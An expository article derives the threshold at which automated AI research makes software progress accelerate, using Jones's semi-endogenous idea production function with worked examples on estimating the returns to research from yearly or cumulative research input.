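# Deriving the AI software feedback threshold from semi-endogenous idea production functions

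## Idea production functions and the feedback question

The AI software feedback threshold is a condition from the economics of technical progress. It applies when AI systems do all the research that makes AI software more efficient and the stock of computer chips stays the same. Software efficiency, written A, is how much AI performance a fixed amount of computing power yields. A doubles when researchers find a way to get the same result with half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

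When AI systems do the research, a gain in their efficiency also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more of them. But each gain uses up a good idea, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. The feedback question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner when hardware is fixed.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency (A) doubles for each doubling of research input. Research input is the effective amount of research that people or AI systems do per unit of time. Suppose a doubling of A doubles the research input. The extra research then produces r further doublings of A, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

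Full automation therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues, who quote him, reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits progress.

### From Romer's equation to Jones's

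An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the amount of research being done and how far the technology has already come. The version AI researchers now use comes from economists' attempts to explain why incomes in rich countries keep rising.

Paul Romer gave the modern form of that explanation in 1990, in work that later won him a Nobel Prize. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, summarises its central point as the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Romer also needed an account of where ideas come from. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces it to a simple equation:

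new ideas = δ L A

Here "new ideas" means the amount by which A rises per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, δL, which changes only with the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers therefore produces steady growth forever, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate.

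The historical record does not fit a model in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, finds that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. The model implies that growth should have risen about eightfold too, but growth in the United States stayed roughly stable over that period. Constant growth of 1.8 percent a year describes American income per person very well back to 1870.

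The equation could still hold if some other change happened to offset the rise in research. Jones (1995) considers this possibility in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. American growth rates show no large, lasting changes, so the factors that drive growth in a model must either show none themselves or offset each other exactly. He concludes that many models built on research spending fail this test.

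In a companion article of the same year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) kept Romer's framework and changed the equation for ideas. In general form it reads:

new ideas = δ L^λ A^φ

Romer's equation is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1. Jones requires φ to be below 1. In the 1998 draft, he objects that φ = 1 would require past discoveries to raise the productivity of today's researchers in one very specific proportion, and that with a growing population the growth rate would then itself grow exponentially. The historical data do not show how far below 1 φ lies. Jones concedes in the 2004 chapter that they do not necessarily exclude a value of 0.95, and that an economy with φ = 0.95 cannot behave very differently from one with φ = 1.

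### What λ and β measure

For the feedback question it helps to write the law as a growth rate. Dividing Jones's equation by A, writing I for research input and θ for the constant, and setting β = 1 − φ gives:

growth of A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the Jones law of motion in *Estimating Idea Production*. Jones applied it to total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output not explained by labour and capital. Other economists have since applied it to individual technologies, including computer hardware, farming and medicine. For AI software, A is software efficiency.

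The exponent λ measures the returns to simultaneous research, meaning the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research input at a given moment rises by 1 percent. Doubling research input doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, which suggests a value below 1, though Jones allows any positive value in the 2021 paper.

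The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. It is the percentage fall in the growth rate of A, at fixed research input, for each 1 percent rise in A. When β is positive, the same proportional gain in A takes more research as A rises. If β is 1, the growth rate at fixed research input halves each time A doubles. If β is 2, it falls to a quarter.

Past discoveries can help researchers even when β is positive, because β concerns proportional gains. The parameter φ is the net of two opposing effects that Jones describes in the 2004 chapter. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, but they can also deplete the supply of ideas, as in a pond of 100 fish where each catch makes the next one harder. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive and the first effect is larger, so a researcher adds more to A per year than before, though less in proportion to the existing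 A. When β is above 1, φ is negative, and even additions of a constant absolute size get harder.

The ratio r equals λ/(1 − φ), so it exceeds the threshold of 1 exactly when λ + φ > 1. If duplication keeps λ at or below 1, φ must be positive for r to exceed 1. AI systems would have to work in a field where existing knowledge helps researchers more than the depletion of easy ideas hurts them.

The law also restricts what can serve as A. Erdil and colleagues recommend the law when exponentially growing research input should eventually produce exponentially growing A, and they use this test to choose between a measured quantity, its logarithm and its exponential. For example, a chess program's playing strength grows by adding Elo points, while its efficiency grows by multiplication, as it needs half and then a quarter of the computing time for the same strength. An analyst who used Elo points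 as A instead of the efficiency multiplier would get a different β, and so a different r, from the same history.

### Balanced growth and the definition of r

On a balanced growth path, A and I each grow at a constant rate. Finding the relation between the two rates takes three steps. First, take logarithms of both sides of the law:

log(growth of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I

Next, differentiate with respect to time. The left side is constant on a balanced growth path, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of log θ is also zero, since θ is a constant. The derivative of log A is the growth rate of A, and the derivative of log I is the growth rate of I. This leaves:

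0 = −β × (growth of A) + λ × (growth of I)

Rearranging gives the result:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of I

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Erdil and colleagues derive it in the same way. They note that dividing one growth rate by the other gives a quick estimate of r when data are scarce, and that this works best when both series grow exponentially.

If λ = 1, β = 2 and research input grows 5 percent a year, then r is one half and A grows 2.5 percent a year. In one year I^λ rises by 5 percent, and A^β, the square of A, also rises by about 5 percent. The two cancel, so the growth rate of A stays the same. Research input doubles about every 14 years and A about every 28, so each doubling of research input brings half a doubling of A.

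If the system starts off the balanced path, it moves towards it. The same differentiation shows that the growth rate of A changes at a proportional rate of λ × (growth of I) − β × (growth of A). If A in the example is growing at 5 percent a year instead of 2.5, the formula gives 5 − 10 = −5 percent, so the growth rate initially shrinks by about a twentieth per year and keeps falling towards 2.5 percent. If A starts out growing more slowly than 2.5 percent, the result is positive and growth speeds up.

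For the same reason, r describes the eventual effect of doubling research input, which takes time to arrive. In the 2021 paper, Jones finds that the level of A on the balanced path is proportional to research input raised to the power λ/β. If a government doubles the research staff overnight and the staff then resumes growing at 5 percent a year, the growth rate of A in the example doubles at once to 5 percent, then gradually falls back to 2.5 percent. In the long run, A is about 41 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, which is half a doubling, and it grows no faster than before.

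### Why the theory is called semi-endogenous

Economists call a growth theory endogenous when growth results from choices inside the model, such as how many people do research, and exogenous when the modeller assumes it. Jones's modification of Romer's model is called semi-endogenous because research generates the growth, yet the long-run growth rate depends only on parameters that economists usually take as given, including the rate of population growth. Population growth matters because it increases the number of researchers, and on the balanced path A can keep growing at a constant rate only if the number of researchers, or their effectiveness, keeps growing.

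In the worked case, with λ = 1 and β = 2, if A initially grows at 2.5 percent a year and research input stays fixed, A takes 60 years to double. The next doubling takes 240 years, and each later one takes four times as long as the one before. A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The same happens for any β above 0, though more slowly when β is smaller. At β = 0, Romer's case, fixed research input can sustain growth indefinitely, and λ/β has no finite value.

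This long-run claim is compatible with population growth having contributed little to past growth. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a rising share of people doing research, none of which can continue indefinitely.

This result assumes that A can affect how hard research is, but that population growth determines the growth of research input, I. That premise would no longer hold once AI systems do the research, because the number of them that a fixed stock of chips can run grows with A. I could then grow even if the human population did not. Jones lists machines replacing people in producing ideas among the forces that could raise growth.

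### Reading other authors' notation

Economists write this law in several ways. Jones says "I go back and forth in my own papers" between the β and φ versions. He likes β because it is positive, and φ because its sign shows whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones.

| Source | Law of motion | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 1998 | new ideas = δ L A^φ | β = 1 − φ, λ = 1 |
| Jones, 2004 | new ideas = ν L^λ A^φ | β = 1 − φ |
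| Jones, 2021 | growth of A = R^λ A^(−β) | same β |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | growth of A = θ A^(−β) I^λ | same β |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | new ideas = L^λ A^(1−β) | same β |

The letter φ needs the most care, because it can stand for two different quantities. In Jones's papers it is the exponent on A in the equation for new ideas, and it equals 1 − β. An author who starts from the growth rate of A and gives the name φ to the exponent on A there means −β, a number smaller by exactly 1. Before converting a published φ into r, a reader has to check whether the left side of the equation is the growth rate of A or the absolute increase in A. (β has its own trap: in the 1998 draft Jones also uses that letter for the exponent linking the number of products in an economy to its population.)

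Mixing up the two conventions can move an estimate of r across most of the range that matters. In the worked case β is 2, so Jones's φ is −1. Someone who mistook that −1 for the exponent in the growth-rate equation would conclude that β is 1. With λ = 1, they would then calculate r as 1, exactly at the threshold, instead of the correct value of one half.

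## Counting research input per year or cumulatively

The ratio λ/β compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of yearly research input, I. Many writers on AI use r for a ratio that instead uses the growth of cumulative research input, Q, which is the sum of all research up to a given date. The two ratios are equal if research input has grown exponentially for a long time, or if λ = 1. Otherwise they can differ enough that one is above the threshold and the other below it for the same technology.

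### Software doublings per doubling of total research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the cumulative version in Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative software research doubles. Davidson had earlier used the same form for hardware, with r as the number of times computing power per dollar doubled for each doubling of cumulative, inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research. He estimated r at about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

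"Software" in this definition is slightly broader than the efficiency A, because a new capability also counts as a doubling if it raises AI systems' cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

r determines how much research each further doubling of software takes. Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far and r = 1. Software doubles when the total reaches 2,000 and again when it reaches 4,000, so the first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years and the second takes 2,000. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Forethought calculates this factor as 2.69 for r = 0.7 and 1.26 for r = 3.

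The report gives three reasons for relating software to cumulative research. First, researchers find the easier ideas first, so steady progress requires cumulative research to keep growing. Second, each idea tends to improve software by some proportion, so a constant stream of ideas makes software grow exponentially. Third, software and cumulative research can grow at different rates, so one doubling of cumulative research can bring several doublings of software or only part of one.

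Q gives every researcher-year the same weight, so ten people working for one month add as much to it as one person working for ten months. Forethought uses this simplification in its projections but calls it unrealistic, because people who work in parallel get in one another's way. In Jones's law, the simplification amounts to setting λ = 1. To see the effect of other values of λ, one has to solve the law for the level of A.

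### Solving the law of motion

The starting point is Jones's law:

growth of A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Multiplying both sides by A^β moves everything that involves A to the left. The left side is then A^β times the growth rate of A, which by the chain rule equals 1/β times the rate at which A^β changes. So, for β above 0:

rate of change of A^β = βθ I^λ

The right side depends only on the research going on at that moment. A^β therefore rises by an amount that the current research input sets, whatever level A has already reached. Adding up these increases between date 0 and date t gives the closed-form solution in Erdil and colleagues:

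A(t)^β − A(0)^β = βθ × (sum of I^λ from date 0 to date t)

The sum on the right is a λ-weighted version of cumulative research input. If λ = 1, it equals Q. If λ = 0.5, a year of work by 100 researchers counts as 10 and a year of work by 4 researchers counts as 2, so each researcher counts for less in a larger team.

If A started from a negligible level, the term A(0)^β can be ignored, and A is proportional to the weighted sum raised to the power 1/β. With λ = 1, A therefore doubles 1/β times for each doubling of Q. Since λ/β also equals 1/β in that case, the two definitions of r agree however staffing changed over time.

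### Steady exponential growth

If λ is not 1, the two definitions still agree when research input has grown at a constant rate for a long time. Call that rate g. The sum of all past input is then:

Q = I / g

A field that now has 10 researchers and has always grown 10 percent a year has accumulated 10/0.1 = 100 researcher-years. Because the growth rate g is constant, cumulative input Q stays a fixed multiple of yearly input I, so both double in the same amount of time.

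Because I^λ grows at the rate λg, the weighted sum is I^λ/(λg). When I doubles, the weighted sum and A^β both rise by a factor of 2^λ, so A rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β). A therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of either I or Q.

This agreement allows estimates published under one definition to be used under the other. Forethought defines r with cumulative research, but suggests estimating it by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. It also takes its estimate for image recognition from Erdil and colleagues, who estimate λ/β and note that Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds divides growth rates. Using estimates this way is sound for a field whose input has grown steadily through many doublings, but for other fields it relies on λ being close to 1.

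### Doubling the team or doubling the time

If a field has a constant number of researchers, yearly input I never doubles, but cumulative input Q does, because the same people keep working. The weighted sum and Q both rise in proportion to time, so A^β is proportional to Q, and each doubling of Q brings 1/β doublings of A. The exponent λ doesn't appear in this result because the number of researchers doesn't change.

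Take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, and start from 10 researchers who have worked for 10 years, which makes 100 researcher-years. There are two simple ways to have reached 200 instead:

| History | Q | Weighted sum, relative to start | A, relative to start | Doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers for 10 years | 100 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 20 researchers for 10 years | 200 | 1.41 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 10 researchers for 20 years | 200 | 2 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

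Doubling the team gives λ/β = 1.25 doublings of A. Doubling the time, which adds no further duplication, gives 1/β = 2.5. A field that starts with no researchers and adds the same number every year gets about 1.9 doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research input.

The feedback loop depends on running more AI researchers at the same time, so the relevant ratio is r = λ/β. An analyst who instead used 1/β, estimated from a field with flat staffing, would overstate r whenever λ is below 1. This error reverses the conclusion when β lies between λ and 1, because 1/β is then above the threshold of 1 while λ/β is below it. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, for example, the field with flat staffing shows 1.25 doublings of A per doubling of Q, but λ/β is 0.625.

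In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sets automated research effort at a given date equal to the efficiency of AI systems times the stock of compute that runs them. This effort is the amount of research under way at one moment, so it corresponds to I. With compute fixed, I is proportional to A.

Under the law, one extra unit of Q raises A by θ A^(1−β) I^(λ−1), which is the yearly increase in A divided by the yearly research. Along this path, replacing I with A makes this proportional to A^(λ−β), so each extra unit of A requires research proportional to A^(β−λ). Adding up this research makes Q proportional to A^(1+β−λ) once A is far above its starting level. A therefore doubles 1/(1+β−λ) times per doubling of Q.

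In the example with β = 0.4 this is 1.11, which is lower than λ/β = 1.25 but still above 1, because 1/(1+β−λ) exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. With β = 0.8 it is 0.77, which is below 1, as λ/β is. The cumulative definition, applied to automated research itself, would therefore correctly show whether progress speeds up, though with a different number. The risk is in using a number from a human field that grew in some other way.

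### A measure that works on any path

The weighted sum can also be put into a form that always returns λ/β. Raise it to the power 1/λ:

λ-weighted cumulative input = (sum of I^λ)^(1/λ)

Erdil and colleagues use this weighted input in place of yearly input when they refine the simple ratio of growth rates. If A started from a negligible level, it doubles λ/β times for each doubling of weighted input, whatever path research input took. Weighted input equals Q when λ = 1, and it is proportional to I when research input grows at a steady exponential rate. For the ten researchers who worked twice as long, the sum of I^λ doubles, and raising it to the power 1/0.5 makes weighted input grow by a factor of 4. Each of those two doublings produces 1.25 doublings of A, which gives the 2.5 in the table.

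The drawback is that the analyst must know λ before computing the measure. λ can't be estimated from data on a field in steady exponential growth, because such data determine only the ratio λ/β. Steady growth makes the two definitions agree, but it also prevents the analyst from estimating the exponent that would be needed if growth stopped being steady.

Erdil and colleagues also derive a condition under which the yearly figures are enough even without steady growth. If research input rises throughout the period and λ is large, dividing average growth rates gives nearly the right r, because the highest recent inputs dominate the weighted sum and the sum moves almost in step with the latest value of I. With a small λ, earlier years keep much of their weight and this method can give a badly wrong r, as it does for a chess engine in the same paper.

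### When research input jumps

The level of A is proportional to I^(λ/β) only on a balanced growth path, so this rule does not apply to a sudden change in staffing.

Take λ = β = 1 and suppose that A is proportional to Q. The field has accumulated 100 researcher-years and has 10 researchers, so Q and A grow at 10/100, or 10 percent a year. The staff then jumps to 100 and stays there. The proportionality rule predicts that A rises tenfold overnight and then stops growing. The law predicts the following:

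| Years after the jump | Q | A, relative to its old level | Growth of A per year | Doublings of A divided by doublings of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 25% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 20 | 5% | 1.30 |

Software growth jumps to 100 percent a year and then falls. Software doubles in the first year but takes nine years to reach ten times its old level, and by then it is growing at 10 percent a year again.

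The last column shows the estimate an analyst would get by dividing the doublings of A by the doublings of yearly staff (3.32 for a tenfold rise). The estimate is 0.30 after one year, reaches the true value of 1 in year nine, and keeps rising because software continues to improve while the staff stays the same. Dividing by the doublings of Q instead gives 1 at every date, since A and Q rise in proportion.

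If the staff instead resumes growing at 10 percent a year after the jump, A after t years is 10 − 9e^(−0.1t) times what it would have been without the jump. The ratio is about 5.5 after seven years, and its gap to 10 shrinks by roughly a tenth each year.

Automating AI research would be a jump of this kind. Forethought expects that AI systems able to do all software research would soon do orders of magnitude more of it than people do. It describes the result as faster progress, with the doubling time of software efficiency falling from about six months to perhaps one or two.

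This guess implies much weaker returns to simultaneous research than λ = 1, at which a hundredfold rise in research input would make progress a hundred times faster. A speed-up of three to six times corresponds to a λ of about 0.24 to 0.39, unless something else holds progress back, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The initial speed-up depends on λ alone, so its size can't be worked out from an estimate of r.

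### When the early history is missing

Counting research input cumulatively requires a figure for the research done before the data begin, which few fields have. Records of researchers or spending often start long after the research did, and it may be unclear which earlier work belongs to the same field.

Forethought uses an example in which AI systems write research papers, and three successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers. Counting from zero gives running totals of 2, 8 and 26. The total quadruples over the second doubling and grows by a factor of 3.25 over the third, which gives an r of 0.50 and then 0.59. If one earlier paper existed, the totals are 1, 3, 9 and 27, so each doubling of efficiency takes a tripling of the total and r is 0.63 throughout. Omitting that one paper makes r look too low, and the error shrinks as the record lengthens.

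The same happens with years of data. Let λ = β = 1, so that the true r is 1, and let staff grow continuously at 10 percent a year from 10 researchers. An analyst has ten years of records, starts the count of Q at zero, and compares year five with year ten. Counted Q rises from 65 to 172, or 1.40 doublings, while A rises by 0.72 doublings, so the estimate of r is 0.51. With thirty years of records, comparing year fifteen with year thirty gives an estimate of 0.88.

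The usual repair is to estimate the missing stock. If research input was already growing at a constant rate g before the records begin, the stock at the start is I/g, which is 100 researcher-years here. The estimate is then only as good as the guess about g. Had the analyst assumed earlier growth of 20 percent a year, the starting stock would come out at 50, and with 5 percent it would come out at 200. Comparing the first and last years of the record gives:

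| Assumed earlier growth | Assumed starting stock | r from 10 years of data | r from 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10% (true) | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 200 | 1.61 | 1.27 |

Assuming too small a starting stock makes Q seem to grow faster than it did, which lowers the estimate of r, while assuming too large a stock raises it. With ten years of data, this choice moves the estimate from well below the threshold to well above it, though the technology is the same. The assumption matters less the more input has grown since the records began. In this example, staff doubles about every seven years, so ten years cover less than one and a half doublings and the assumed stock still makes up a large part of the total.

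The closed-form solution offers a way round the missing stock, because the starting level of A already contains the effect of all earlier research. Erdil and colleagues apply the solution twice, from a reference date 0 to two later dates 1 and 2, and divide one result by the other. The constants β and θ cancel:

[(A(2)/A(0))^β − 1] / [(A(1)/A(0))^β − 1] = (sum of I^λ from 0 to 2) / (sum of I^λ from 0 to 1)

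Every quantity in the equation except λ and β comes from the period with records. An analyst who assumes a value for λ can try values of β until the two sides match. In the ten-year example, A is 1.65 times its starting level after five years and 2.72 times after ten, and the ratio of research sums is 2.65. The left side is also 2.65 with β = 1, but it is 2.28 with β = 0.5 and 3.72 with β = 2, so only the true value, β = 1, fits.

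With real data, a small measurement error can change the estimate a lot. If the measured value of A in year five were 5 percent too high, the best-fitting β would be 1.41, and the estimate of r would be 0.71 instead of 1. The equation removes the bias from the missing stock, but a short record still contains little information about β.

Erdil and colleagues also give a simpler version that drops the two subtractions of 1. It is accurate when A(1)^β is much larger than A(0)^β, so the reference date must be far enough in the past. They point out that it is hard to know how far is enough, because the condition depends on β, which is the unknown. If A had started from zero, going back indefinitely would make the approximation exact, but few fields have followed the law with the same parameters for that long. In the ten-year example, the simpler version gives the same 0.51 as counting Q from zero,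 because dropping the subtractions amounts to ignoring all research before the reference date.

### Choosing between the two measures

Yearly input is the better choice for estimating r when research input has grown at a roughly constant rate through several doublings. The ratio of growth rates then equals λ/β for any value of λ, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate the earlier stock of research input.

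The analyst should use cumulative input when research input has jumped, stalled or grown unevenly and there is good reason to think λ is close to 1. The estimate should include a starting stock, and the analyst should recompute r with half and twice that stock. If the resulting values of r fall on both sides of 1, the record is too short to show whether r exceeds 1. When input is uneven and λ is likely to be well below 1, the λ-weighted measure should replace Q, and the analyst should state a range for λ.

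For a projection, put yearly input into the law of motion and let A accumulate from its present level.

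## Deriving r > 1 when software supplies its own researchers

Jones's law turns any path of research input (I) into a path of software efficiency (A). When people do the research, I depends on hiring and budgets, which the law doesn't cover. When AI systems do it, I depends on A, and four assumptions settle how:

- AI systems do all the research.
- The stock of chips that runs them stays fixed.
- The research those chips can do at any moment is proportional to A.
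- λ and β keep the same values as software improves.

The first three assumptions give I = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI uses this relation, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from it.

Holding chips fixed is a reasonable simplification over short periods. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

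### Substituting into the law

Replacing I with cA in Jones's law gives:

growth of A = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The terms θ and c^λ are constants, so the growth rate of A changes only through A^(λ−β) and rises with A if λ > β. Since β is positive, this condition is equivalent to λ/β > 1, or r > 1. Since β = 1 − φ, it is also equivalent to λ + φ > 1.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, so it rises by about 7 percent each time software doubles. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, r is 0.625 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.3), so it falls by about 19 percent with each doubling. If λ equals β, the growth rate is constant and software improves exponentially, which Epoch AI calls a knife-edge case.

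Below the threshold, software in this model still improves without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling. In the example with β = 0.8, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, so the eleventh takes eight times as long as the first.

### The same condition from cumulative research

The derivation also works with cumulative research input (Q). Let λ = 1, and suppose that software started from a negligible level. The solution of Jones's law then makes A proportional to Q^(1/β), which is Q^r. Since AI systems do the research, yearly input I is also proportional to Q^r. Q grows by I each year, so its growth rate is I/Q:

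growth of Q is proportional to Q^r / Q = Q^(r−1)

The growth rate of cumulative research, Q, rises with Q exactly when r is above 1. Each time Q doubles, its growth rate rises by 19 percent if r is 1.25 and falls by 13 percent if r is 0.8.

When λ is below 1, W, the sum of I^λ, replaces Q. Under Jones's law, A^β is proportional to W, so A^λ is proportional to W^(λ/β), or W^r. W increases at the rate I^λ, which is also proportional to A^λ. The growth rate of W is therefore proportional to W^(r−1), whatever the value of λ.

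Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same exponent in a more general model, in which people still do some of the research tasks. Each 1 percent increase in cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, eventually changes the growth rate of A by r − 1 percent, so an r of 1.25 raises it by 0.25 percent. In that model r is the smaller of two ratios, because AI systems must also take over research tasks fast enough.

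### The argument in doublings

The condition can also be derived without calculus. Suppose λ = 1 and the last doubling of software took 1,000 researcher-years of AI work, which an average of 1,000 AI researchers finished in twelve months. The chips now run twice as many AI researchers, so an average of 2,000 will work on the next doubling. That doubling is harder and needs 2^(1/r) times as much research.

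Suppose 1,000 researchers take twelve months to double software efficiency, and that this doubles the research workforce to 2,000. If r is 1, the second doubling needs 2,000 researcher-years and again takes twelve months. If r is 1.25, it needs about 1,740 and takes 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, it needs about 2,380 and takes 14.3 months. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 because the workforce then grows by a larger factor than the research needed for the next doubling.

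With λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 41 percent, so the difficulty of the next doubling must rise by less than 41 percent. This requires β to be below 0.5.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares this to long-run human population growth. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it, so doubling the population more than doubled the food supply. The extra food supported more people, and on average the next doubling came sooner.

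### What changes without AI feedback

If a fixed number of people do the research, I is constant and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β). That rate rises with A only if β is negative (φ above 1), meaning that each percentage gain in software makes the next one easier.

With AI feedback, A also raises research input, which adds λ to the exponent on A. The requirement on φ falls from φ > 1 to φ > 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, φ only has to exceed 0.5.

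Available estimates suggest that fixed human research can't meet the stricter requirement, φ > 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also find values below 1. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider φ > 1 fairly implausible because it would allow an intelligence explosion with a constant number of human researchers and no AI researchers.

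Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, note that a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones gives β < 0 as the condition for infinite progress in finite time. Their own condition is weaker because research input in their model rises with the level of software. Applying β < 0 to fully automated research would wrongly rule out acceleration for every β between 0 and λ.

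### Direction and pace

How quickly progress speeds up or slows down depends on λ as well as r. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Since β = λ/r, the exponent λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), and:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(−λ(1−1/r))

The sign of 1 − 1/r depends on whether r is above or below 1. Multiplying by λ changes the size of the exponent but never its sign. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the formula gives:

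| r | λ | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Months for the eleventh doubling | Months for the first ten doublings | Months for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.871 | 3 | 70 | 93 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 6 | 90 | 179 |
| 1 | any | 1 | 12 | 120 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.091 | 29 | 183 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.189 | 68 | 295 | no limit |

With r = 1.25 and λ = 1, successive doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, a geometric series that sums to 12/(1 − 0.871), or about 93 months. Halving λ at the same r nearly doubles the total, to 179 months. Below the threshold, raising λ at a fixed r makes progress slow down faster, because β rises too.

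Acceleration can therefore be mild even when r is large. Davidson and Houlden give an example with r = 2.5 and an exponent of 0.3 in place of λ, which combines duplicated work with the limited role of labour in research. The speed of progress then doubles about once every five or six doublings of software. With r = 1.25 and λ = 1, it doubles once every five doublings, so the case with half the r accelerates slightly more per doubling.

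An analyst can estimate only r from data on a field in steady growth, and so might know that progress would accelerate without knowing whether the acceleration would take years or decades.

The speed of feedback also depends on how quickly research starts out. Under the four assumptions, when r is above 1, the time until the equation reaches infinity is:

time remaining = 1 / [(λ − β) × current growth rate of A]

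In the example with λ = 1, the initial growth rate is about 65 percent a year and λ − β is 0.2, so the remaining time is about 7.7 years, or 93 months again. Doubling the initial growth rate would halve that time without changing r. A sudden increase in research when automation happens can therefore bring the date much closer.

Fast progress does not prove that r is above 1, because a field can grow quickly while its growth rate is falling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) studies a model with delayed feedback and finds that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback amplifies itself. The length of the delay affects how soon any amplification becomes visible.

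### The infinite endpoint

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so A becomes infinite on a definite date in the equation. Tadepalli proves that in his model the conditions for lasting acceleration and for an infinite endpoint are the same. The infinity comes from assuming that λ and β stay constant at every level of software. Real software cannot be infinitely efficient, because any useful task takes some operations and a finite stock of chips can perform only a finite number of them.

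Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Under the law derived above, once the growth rate has risen tenfold, only a tenth of the original time remains before A becomes infinite. If the tenfold rise took exactly 1.5 years, the remaining time would be about two months. The tenfold speed-up may be possible, but the infinite endpoint can't be a forecast.

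Davidson and Houlden replace the infinite endpoint with a ceiling on software. They guess that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below this ceiling when AI systems first automate AI research. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. They say this rule could be too aggressive or too conservative.

A ceiling can end the acceleration long before software gets near it. Suppose r starts at 1.25, λ is 1 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, about a billionfold improvement. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, r falls by about 0.042 per doubling and reaches 1 after six doublings, when software is only 64 times better than at the start. The doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7 and then lengthens.

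The condition r > 1 therefore means that progress is accelerating at the present level of software, and the acceleration lasts only as long as r stays above 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

The number 1 comes from the assumption that AI research labour is proportional to A. If labour instead grows as A^m, then I = cA^m, and the substitution gives:

growth of A is proportional to A^(λm−β)

The growth rate rises with A when λm > β, or equivalently when r > 1/m. If a 1 percent gain in A adds 2 percent to AI research labour, m is 2 and r has to exceed 0.5. If it adds half a percent, m is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2.

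In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues model an economy with a different threshold. Research input comes from capital, such as machines and buildings, which builds up out of output. Better technology raises output, which adds to capital, which raises output again. If output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, capital grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A on a balanced growth path, so m is 1/(1 − α) and the threshold is 1 − α. If α is one third, r only has to exceed about 0.67.

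The same issue arises when two analysts measure software differently, one recording A and the other B = A^k. B's growth rate is k times A's, so the second analyst's r is k times larger. The AI workforce is proportional to A, and therefore to B^(1/k), so the second analyst's threshold is k instead of 1. The two analysts therefore agree about whether progress accelerates.

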